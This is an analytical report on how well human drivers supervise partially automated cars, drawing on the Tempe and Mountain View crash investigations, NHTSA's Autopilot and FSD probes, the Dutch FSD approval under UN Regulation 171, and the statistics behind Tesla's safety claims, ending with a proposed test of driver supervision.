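Investigators have published far less about the Fairfield crash than about two fatal crashes in March 2018, one in Tempe, Arizona, and the other in Mountain View, California. NHTSA has also looked for patterns in hundreds of Autopilot crashes and in nine crashes of cars using FSD in poor visibility.

### What to ask about a crash

To learn about supervision from a crash, a reader needs to know:

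- when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard
- what the system had perceived by then, and what it planned to do
- what the car told the driver, and when
- where the driver was looking
- when the driver or the system first braked or steered

Investigators learn most when they know both how long the hazard was visible and where the driver was looking. If the hazard was visible for eight seconds and the driver was looking at a phone, she neglected the task of supervising. If she was looking at the road during that time, she may have expected the car to act, like many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track. If the hazard appeared half a second before impact, even an attentive driver could not have prevented the crash.

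### Tempe: a trained operator and a changing label

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but the system was still in development, so a human operator had to watch it continuously. The operator's job was therefore much like a Level 2 driver's.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

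| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the left lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
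| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't detect that she was walking from left to right, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, like traffic. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

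By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such situations because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal that it had started. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a collision, so the software only planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert.

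The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

An attentive operator could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian, who was in plain view. The NTSB calculates that the operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact. This underestimates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian. At the braking force that police measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, so the operator had 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, in which to start braking.

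The forward-facing video makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was, because the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew to look for somebody, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed the pedestrian later.

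### What Uber had done to keep its operators watching

The operator was better prepared than a Tesla buyer. She had completed at least three weeks of training in a programme that used motorized dummies to simulate pedestrians stepping into the road, and she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them.

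The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that she monitored the system too little because it rarely failed. It also calls one of her long looks down "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". In the terms used earlier, that look was deliberate neglect, and over-reliance may have made looking away feel safe. The crash can't show how much each contributed.

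Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, checking the planned path and noting unusual events. After Uber installed a simpler tablet for these notes, it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars.

The second person's main job wasn't to watch for pedestrians, so they might have missed this one too. But the NTSB points out that a colleague also reminds the operator of her responsibilities, and she probably wouldn't have streamed a show with someone sitting beside her. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

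Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could brake even if the operator was looking at a phone. Uber turned it off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

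### Mountain View: a car that steered towards a barrier

Five days later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, where an exit lane split off to the left. The split left a paved triangle between the exit and the main road, with a concrete barrier at the far end. The car moved left into the triangle and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. The 38-year-old driver died. The cushion was already damaged and no longer worked, which made his injuries worse, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

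In the three seconds before it hit the barrier, the car sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph, and investigators found no braking or evasive steering, according to the preliminary report quoted in Fully Loaded's *Vehicle drove into damaged 'crash cushion', according to preliminary US report*. Cruise control speeds up like this when it detects no obstacle, so the software probably hadn't recognized the barrier as one.

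Tesla said a week after the crash that the driver had had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view of the barrier. He may have had less time than that to notice the system's error, which he could see only once the car started to move towards the triangle. Thousands of cars pass that barrier safely, so seeing it gives a driver no reason to act until his own car leaves its lane.

Three seconds before impact, the car was about 90 metres from the barrier. Stopping from 62 mph with hard braking takes about 55 metres, so a driver who noticed the problem only then would have had just over a second to press the brake. Steering back would have been more likely to prevent the crash, if the adjacent lane was clear. A driver who was watching the road could also have seen the car cross the lane marking.

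According to the NTSB's finding of probable cause, Autopilot steered into the triangle because of its limitations, and the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, "likely from a cell phone game application", and relied too much on the system. The investigators could be more certain about distraction in Tempe, where a camera had filmed the operator's face.

The NTSB also said that the Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to the Mountain View crash. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the agency had asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, but Tesla was still checking attention only by the force drivers applied to the steering wheel. The NTSB compared the Mountain View crash with Williston and two other Autopilot crashes, one into a semitrailer and one into a fire engine.

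### Hundreds of Autopilot crashes

The NTSB studies individual crashes in depth, while NHTSA looks for defects that recur across many of them. In June 2022, NHTSA expanded an investigation of Autopilot under the number EA22002. It began with sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. According to NHTSA, the car sounded a collision warning immediately before impact in most of them and braked automatically in about half.

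On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, so an investigator who checked only whether it was on at impact would wrongly exclude some of these crashes. Where there was video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that in many cases drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

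NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, drivers lost control on slippery roads, and in 111, they seem to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

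The accidental switch-offs are a different kind of supervision failure. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on and kept the car at speed, and she may have believed the car was still steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. Other carmakers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves, which makes this mistake less likely.

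NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The distances in the last column are illustrative and are for a car travelling at 70 mph.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 313 metres or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 156 to 313 metres |
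| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 63 to 156 metres |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 63 metres |

In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. At 70 mph, hard braking stops the car in about 70 metres, so a driver who sees a stationary lorry five seconds away has 2.8 seconds to start braking. That is enough if she reacts in 1.5 seconds, but not if she waits much longer to see what the car does. With two seconds' notice she can't stop in time, but she can still slow down or steer.

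NHTSA could also establish how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver didn't steer or steered equally late. At least 60% of the drivers must therefore have done neither until the last second, if at all.

NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not engaged enough and that Autopilot's warnings had not kept them attentive. The drivers met Tesla's criteria for attention when they crashed, which is strong evidence against those criteria. But late braking alone doesn't show where a driver was looking. Some drivers may have seen the hazard and waited for the car to respond, and a reminder to look ahead would have done little for them.

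The figures also cover Autopilot rather than FSD. NHTSA counted 75 crashes involving the beta version of FSD, one of them fatal, but these were among the 489 crashes it set aside.

### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA's investigation led to the December 2023 recall and its stronger warnings. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It argued that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers in combining weak checks on the driver with controls that encouraged confidence in Autopilot.

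NHTSA opened RQ24009, its follow-up inquiry into the recall, on the day it closed EA22002. The visibility figures alone can't show whether the recall worked. If the new warnings had prevented half of each kind of frontal crash, the hazard would still have been visible for at least five seconds in 54% of the rest. NHTSA would need to compare the number of frontal crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads.

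The mix of crashes could still be evidence of how the warnings worked. If they mainly helped distracted drivers look up sooner, they should have prevented more of the crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds than of those in which it was visible for two. A driver who is slow to look up can still avoid a hazard ten seconds away.

### Nine crashes in glare, dust and fog

In October 2024, NHTSA opened PE24031, an investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. It started with four crashes, including one in which a Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents that might be related.

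FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

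An alert has to come well before a crash to be useful. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 109 metres to stop. If a stationary car is ahead, she needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before she would hit it, and earlier if she first has to look up and find it.

Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem of glare.

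On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency says the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is also less likely to notice a real warning.

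Other questions from NHTSA would help outsiders judge the warnings. The agency asks how often the detection software was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. Those counts are needed to calculate d′. NHTSA also asks Tesla to recreate what the display would have shown just before each crash. If the screen showed an empty road, a driver who trusted it had one more reason not to brake.

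The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes that statement has little reason to take over in heavy snow.

An engineering analysis could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, as Transport Topics notes.

### When the driver can't see either

Glare and dust can hide a hazard from both the driver and the cameras. The road then looks empty both through the windscreen and on the screen, so the driver sees no discrepancy and can't catch the system's error.

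Conditions that obscure a camera's view don't always obscure the driver's. A driver can lower the sun visor or move her head, and dirt on a camera doesn't affect her view. NHTSA has not said what the drivers in the nine crashes could see, so some may have had a clear view of the vehicle ahead and trusted the car to brake. Poor visibility for both the driver and the camera is a plausible explanation for such crashes, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

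In fog, a driver supervising the car also needs a lower speed than one driving by hand. Suppose she can see 60 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². Driving by hand, she can stop within 60 metres from a speed of 73 km/h. If she is supervising and waits one more second to see whether the car will brake, she can do so only from 59 km/h. But the car sets the speed, and if it hasn't detected the fog, it may set one suited to a clear day. She therefore has to judge the conditions herself and slow down or take over before any error is visible.

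Radar can help here because it works through fog, dust and sun glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". But more sensors solve only part of the problem. The car in Tempe had radar and lidar and detected the pedestrian, but still failed to predict where she was going.

### The errors that never reach a crash report

Crash investigations record only the errors that drivers missed. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing the road outside marked crossings. In those encounters, either the car responded correctly or the operator stepped in, and no crash report resulted.

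The same number of crashes can therefore occur under very different levels of supervision. For example, we could take the 59 Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds and suppose that every missed error led to a crash.

| Share of such errors that drivers catch | Errors needed to produce 59 crashes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 590 |
| 99% | 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 59,000 |

NHTSA's file would look the same in all three cases. The 54% figure covers only the crashes that remained after drivers had prevented an unknown number of others, so it doesn't measure how often drivers fail, either.

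Harmless lapses also go unrecorded. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Investigators found this lapse only because they examined the video after the crash. Crash counts therefore underestimate both how often supervisors stop watching and how often they succeed.

The public may learn very little even from a fatal crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes reports of three such crashes, but the federal records are redacted. Without knowing what the car detected or where the driver was looking, a reader can't tell whether supervision failed or had no chance to work.

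Crashes are better evidence about what can go wrong than about how often it does. One crash is enough to show that training, a ban on phones and a camera that nobody checks do not guarantee that the operator will pay attention.

### Comparing the four cases

The crashes had different causes, so they need different remedies. A camera that detects phone use might have prevented the crashes in Tempe and Mountain View, but it can't help a driver who is already staring into the sun. The last row of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a finding by the investigators.

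| | Tempe | Mountain View | Autopilot frontal crashes (EA22002) | FSD in poor visibility (EA26002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard visible before impact | 5.6 seconds, or 3.9 after the curve | About 5 seconds, according to Tesla | At least 5 seconds in 54% of crashes with data | Not published |
| The system's error | Kept reclassifying the pedestrian and failed to predict her path | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Failed to avoid something in its path | Failed to recognize poor visibility, and in some crashes lost or never detected a vehicle ahead |
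| Warnings | 0.2 seconds before impact | Attention monitoring that the NTSB judged ineffective | Immediately before impact in most of the first 16 crashes | None until immediately before impact |
| Where the driver was looking | Down towards a phone, on video | Probably at a phone game | Mostly unknown, though many had their hands on the wheel | Not published |
| The driver's response | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | None detected | No braking until the last second in 82%, no steering in 78% | Not published |
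| What might have helped | A live check on her gaze, a second person or Volvo's own braking | A monitor that detects phone use | Better monitoring for distracted drivers, and less trust among those who were watching | An earlier warning, a lower speed or a sensor that fails differently |

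## Judging supervision by tests, approval rules and fleet data

A regulator asked to allow a Level 2 system has to decide whether ordinary drivers will supervise it well enough. Crash investigations can't settle this, because they leave out the errors drivers caught. The regulator can also use approval tests and data from cars already on the road, but neither directly measures how often drivers miss an error.

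### What UN Regulation 171 requires

In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car with a Level 2 system. The main rules are in UN Regulation 171, which calls these systems "driver control assistance systems". The timings below come from the original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If she lets go of the wheel at more than 10 km/h, the car must prompt her within 5 seconds to hold it again, or within 10 seconds if it can confirm she is watching the road. If she still doesn't hold the wheel, the car must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds.

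A driver who keeps looking away from the road must get these warnings, though a carmaker can choose to give them sooner.

| Latest time after she looks away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 390 metres |
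| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 540 metres |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, so a driver who studies the display for five seconds should get a warning. To count as attentive again, she has to look at something relevant to driving for long enough to suit the situation, but the minimum is only 0.2 seconds. Carmakers must also have a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away briefly. If the car starts an emergency stop more than once in a trip, it must disable the system until the next trip.

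The regulation also covers the car's own errors. The carmaker must design the system so that a driver can correct what it does, allowing for the driver's reaction time. The carmaker must also list any conditions that the system can't detect, and justify why this is safe. But the car only has to "aim to" detect when it has reached its limits, so a car that fails to detect glare on one occasion can still comply.

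These rules specify when the car must warn the driver, but the main text sets no minimum share of errors that drivers must catch. The introduction acknowledges that over time drivers tend to supervise a better system less, and that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A car could therefore give every required warning on time while its driver watches the road but fails to respond to a stopped lorry.

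Later amendments have loosened the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. The first set allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip the request to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A second set followed in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative had expressed reservations about the draft, because hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

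### The Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. It used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules (UNN, *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*, 2026).

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis. Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme also included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 customer ride-alongs.

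This is a lot of testing, but RDW's published account doesn't include how often drivers missed an error. In April, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it said the system was "at least as safe as" those systems. Neither statement compares the system with driving by hand. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argues that research has found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which are already mandatory in the EU. If so, FSD could be as safe as other driver assistance systems without preventing more crashes than these mandatory features do.

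RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it didn't define a relevant incident. Dutch roads have roughly one death for every 200 million kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres would probably pass without a death even if the system made no difference. Each car also averaged only about 600 kilometres, which is too little to show how drivers behave after months of use.

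RDW can keep checking, and it has required Tesla to report monthly instead of once a year. The approval can also change. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This gives supervisors more time in town, where the system can drive at up to 55 km/h instead of 75 km/h when the limit is 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a driver needs about 40 metres to stop from 55 km/h, compared with about 62 metres from 75 km/h.

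Regulation 171 requires carmakers to provide information but acknowledges that it can't guarantee drivers will read or understand it. The tutorial and quiz that Dutch drivers must complete before using the system address this gap. Passing the quiz can show what a driver knows on the first day, but it is weak evidence that they will supervise, because more than half of the drivers in the Munich simulator study knew the rule and neglected it.

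### Countries that accepted the Dutch decision

Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves, according to Popa. Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that the Czech Republic had also accepted it by late September, and that Italy's decision in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 EU states. At least six of those 12 approvals, including the Dutch one, therefore rest on the same assessment. If RDW overlooked a problem with supervision, the other five countries had no tests of their own that might have found it.

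Finland's transport agency, by contrast, is assessing the system's safety for itself, particularly in Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026). Drivers in northern Finland have to supervise the system on snow and in long periods of darkness, conditions that Dutch traffic data may not cover well.

EU-wide approval requires the votes of 15 states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries' acceptances don't count as votes, and the first seven countries to accept the system had only about 12% of the population, so support from large countries matters. Germany's transport minister backs approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Approval would widen access to the system without adding evidence about how well people supervise it.

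### The dispute over the confidential file

Outsiders can't check the Dutch assessment because the file is confidential. Popa reports that it has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024. Tesla also asked the Dutch to promise never to make its FSD data public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026). RDW says that carmakers share commercially sensitive information during approval and that the law limits what it can publish.

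Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that the driver monitoring works and for figures on how hands-free driving affects reaction times. It also asks how RDW assessed over-reliance after days, weeks and months of use. RDW's June explanation covers how it tested the system and checked Tesla's data, but not reaction times or long-term use.

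RDW could use a single page to publish basic results, such as how many people it tested, how long they had used the system and how many missed a hazard. These results wouldn't reveal the software and sensor designs that Tesla reasonably wants to keep from competitors, or exactly how the monitoring works, which could help drivers defeat it.

Some of Tesla's evidence is public, and it has serious weaknesses. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, The News' summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla's "evidence dashboard" compares FSD cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, and the others hundreds of millions. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this made it impossible to compare crash rates.

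Even the 1.8 million kilometres that RDW cites is a short distance for counting crashes. If ordinary Teslas had a serious crash every 2 million kilometres on average, a system that made no difference to safety would still have a 41% chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without one.

Tesla therefore also compared how often drivers used the horn and indicators and braked hard. These events are common enough to count, but researchers said some were poor measures of danger. Hard braking is especially difficult to interpret when the driver is supervising FSD, because a driver who rarely brakes hard may have had few emergencies or may have missed some. The study says its results are not "causal estimates".

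The investigation also raised questions about RDW's relationship with Tesla. Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work, and RDW proposed a less detailed review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently". Outsiders can't check what the review left out without seeing the file, though the proposal doesn't prove that RDW missed anything.

### Selling first in the United States

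No regulator has to approve a Level 2 system before it goes on sale in the United States. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks them afterwards, including through the defect investigations described earlier. RDW says that the American and European versions of FSD differ, so experience in one region doesn't transfer directly to the other.

A regulator that waits until after the sale can study ordinary owners who have used the system for months, which an approval test can't easily do. But it usually starts investigating because of crashes or complaints, and by then people may have been hurt. It also needs detailed data from the carmaker.

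European regulators face a similar problem after approval, because they may not learn the miss rate from the periodic reports under Regulation 171. The reports must include serious crashes, distance driven and the number of times the car stopped because the driver wasn't responding, but they don't have to include how often drivers corrected the car or failed to.

### What a crash rate measures

For crashes that the system's errors cause, the crash rate with FSD on is

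errors per mile × share that drivers miss × share of missed errors that end in a crash

A low crash rate may therefore mean that the car rarely makes mistakes, that drivers correct most of them, or that the uncorrected ones are usually harmless. Someone who only wants to know whether the car and driver are safe together today doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but it matters a lot if the software or the drivers are about to change. A crash rate from attentive drivers can't predict how often inattentive ones will crash or show that the car would be safe without a driver.

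Tesla claims that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Its chief financial officer has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk has used a chart to claim "85% less crashes". If the 85% figure is per mile, it nearly matches the sevenfold claim, since 85% fewer crashes means travelling 6.7 times as far between crashes.

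Tesla also used these figures in Europe. It told Swedish regulators in a presentation that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*. Researchers told Reuters that these estimates assume replacing every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla that is at least seven times safer. RDW said that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics".

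### How a comparison can create an advantage

US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized Tesla's method in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. Tesla also compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

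The effects of differences like these multiply. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that FSD has no effect on safety. Drivers crash once every million miles on city streets and once every three million on motorways. FSD drivers do 80% of their miles on motorways, and everyone else does 40%. Newer cars crash two-thirds as often as the average car, and tow-away crashes are 2.5 times as common as airbag crashes.

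| Differences between the two groups | How much safer FSD appears |
|---|---|
| None | No difference |
| Road type | 1.6 times |
| Road type and vehicle age | 2.4 times |
| Road type, vehicle age and definition of a crash | 5.9 times |

The senators don't accuse Tesla of ignoring road type, but even without a difference in road type, the other two differences would make FSD appear 3.75 times safer. Tesla's figure may include a real benefit, but these comparisons can't show how large it is.

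The letter also criticises the time window Tesla uses to count crashes, but this probably distorts the comparison much less than the definition of a crash does. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter window could leave out a crash in which FSD made a dangerous manoeuvre and the driver took over but couldn't recover. Such crashes usually develop quickly, though. In the first Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined, the system switched off less than a second before impact on average. Regulation 171 also uses five seconds for reporting serious crashes.

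Missing data could matter more. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile reception or damage to a car's communication system can prevent it from recording some events. If the worst crashes destroy the equipment that reports them, Tesla's crash count will be too low. Crashes of Teslas driven by hand would be undercounted too, so the missing data would distort a comparison within Tesla's fleet less than one with national figures.

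Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the figures it gave European regulators.

### Federal crash reports and redactions

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires carmakers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It doesn't require them to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven. Without the distance, nobody can turn the reports into a crash rate. A company with 100 reported crashes could have a safer system than one with 10 if its cars had driven 20 times as far.

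The federal crash reports also leave out near misses and traffic violations. Former Tesla employees who labelled video from FSD cars told Reuters they had seen cars narrowly miss children. Tesla therefore has footage of at least some errors that the reports omit.

According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of these crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether such information is confidential, so the senators asked why the agency allows the redactions. They also asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, road type and crash severity, and to provide the data behind any safety claims they make publicly. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies.

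The redactions can hide the information someone studying supervision would need. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. They may have stopped because their drivers were unresponsive, as Regulation 171 would require, or because the software saw an obstacle that wasn't there. If there was no obstacle, an attentive driver might have been able to press the accelerator and move out of danger.

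### Why counting interventions isn't enough

Drivers intervene far more often than they crash, so a carmaker can measure a change in interventions within days. But the number of interventions depends on the driver's caution as well as the car's performance.

In the earlier example, a cautious driver took over unnecessarily ten times a day and a more relaxed one once every five days. If both drive 40 miles a day, the first makes an unnecessary takeover every 4 miles and the second every 200, in the same car with the same software. The relaxed driver also misses more of the car's errors, which makes her miles per takeover look even better.

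This 50-fold difference is twice the improvement that Tesla claims for version 15. A fleet of drivers is unlikely to change that much between two versions, but even a moderate decline in caution would make new software look better than it is. Counting only "critical" interventions helps if the company simulates what the car would have done and counts the interventions that prevented a crash. This count still leaves out every error that the driver missed.

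### A direct test of supervision

The most direct way to measure supervision is to let the car make a dangerous error and see whether the driver catches it. Each driver should face only one silent failure, because after that she will be expecting another. It should also come after long, uneventful use, when over-reliance has had time to develop. A good test could work like this:

1. Choose people at random, rather than from fan forums, among owners who have used the system for at least six months.
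2. Record where they look during several weeks of ordinary driving.
3. Have each owner supervise the car for an hour on a closed road, with a soft dummy car placed near the end of the route.
4. Make the car ignore the dummy without a warning, and make sure that an attentive driver has enough time to stop.
5. Record when she first looks at the dummy, when she moves her hands or feet, when she brakes or steers, and whether she hits it.

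The researchers should decide beforehand that only avoiding the dummy counts as success. They also need a group driving by hand, to find out how many people would hit the dummy without automation. For another group, the car should avoid the dummy by itself, so that researchers can count unnecessary takeovers.

The gaze recordings would separate drivers who never looked at the dummy from those who saw it and waited for the car to brake.

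### How many drivers the test needs

Suppose that every driver avoids the dummy. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because the researchers may have been lucky. If drivers miss a share p of such failures, the chance that none of n drivers does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on the miss rate p is the value at which the chance of seeing no misses among n drivers falls to 5%. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses among 48 drivers, the true rate could therefore be as high as 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 drivers with no misses.

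The more often the car makes a dangerous error, the lower the miss rate has to be. Suppose a regulator will accept one uncaught error per million miles.

| The car errs once every | Highest acceptable miss rate | Drivers needed, if none of them misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 miles | 1% | 300 |
| 100,000 miles | 10% | 30 |

A more reliable car needs a smaller test, because its drivers can miss a larger share of its errors. But its drivers go much longer without seeing an error. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait more than eight years for one in the third car, and no test can reproduce that wait.

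Even a good system could easily fail the 300-driver test. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the chance that none of the drivers missed the dummy would be 22%. The regulator could allow one miss, but it would then need about 470 drivers to show that the rate is below 1%.

A small test is enough to identify a serious problem. If drivers missed 28% of failures, as on the Volvo test track, there would be a less than 4% chance that ten drivers would all succeed. A regulator could therefore start with 20 or 30 drivers and continue only if nearly all succeed.

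Testing fewer people several times each would be cheaper, but they would learn to expect failures. A test result also applies only to the kind of failure tested. A driver who reliably notices a stationary car may still miss a red light, so a regulator that wants to show a miss rate below 1% for each of three errors would need 900 drivers.

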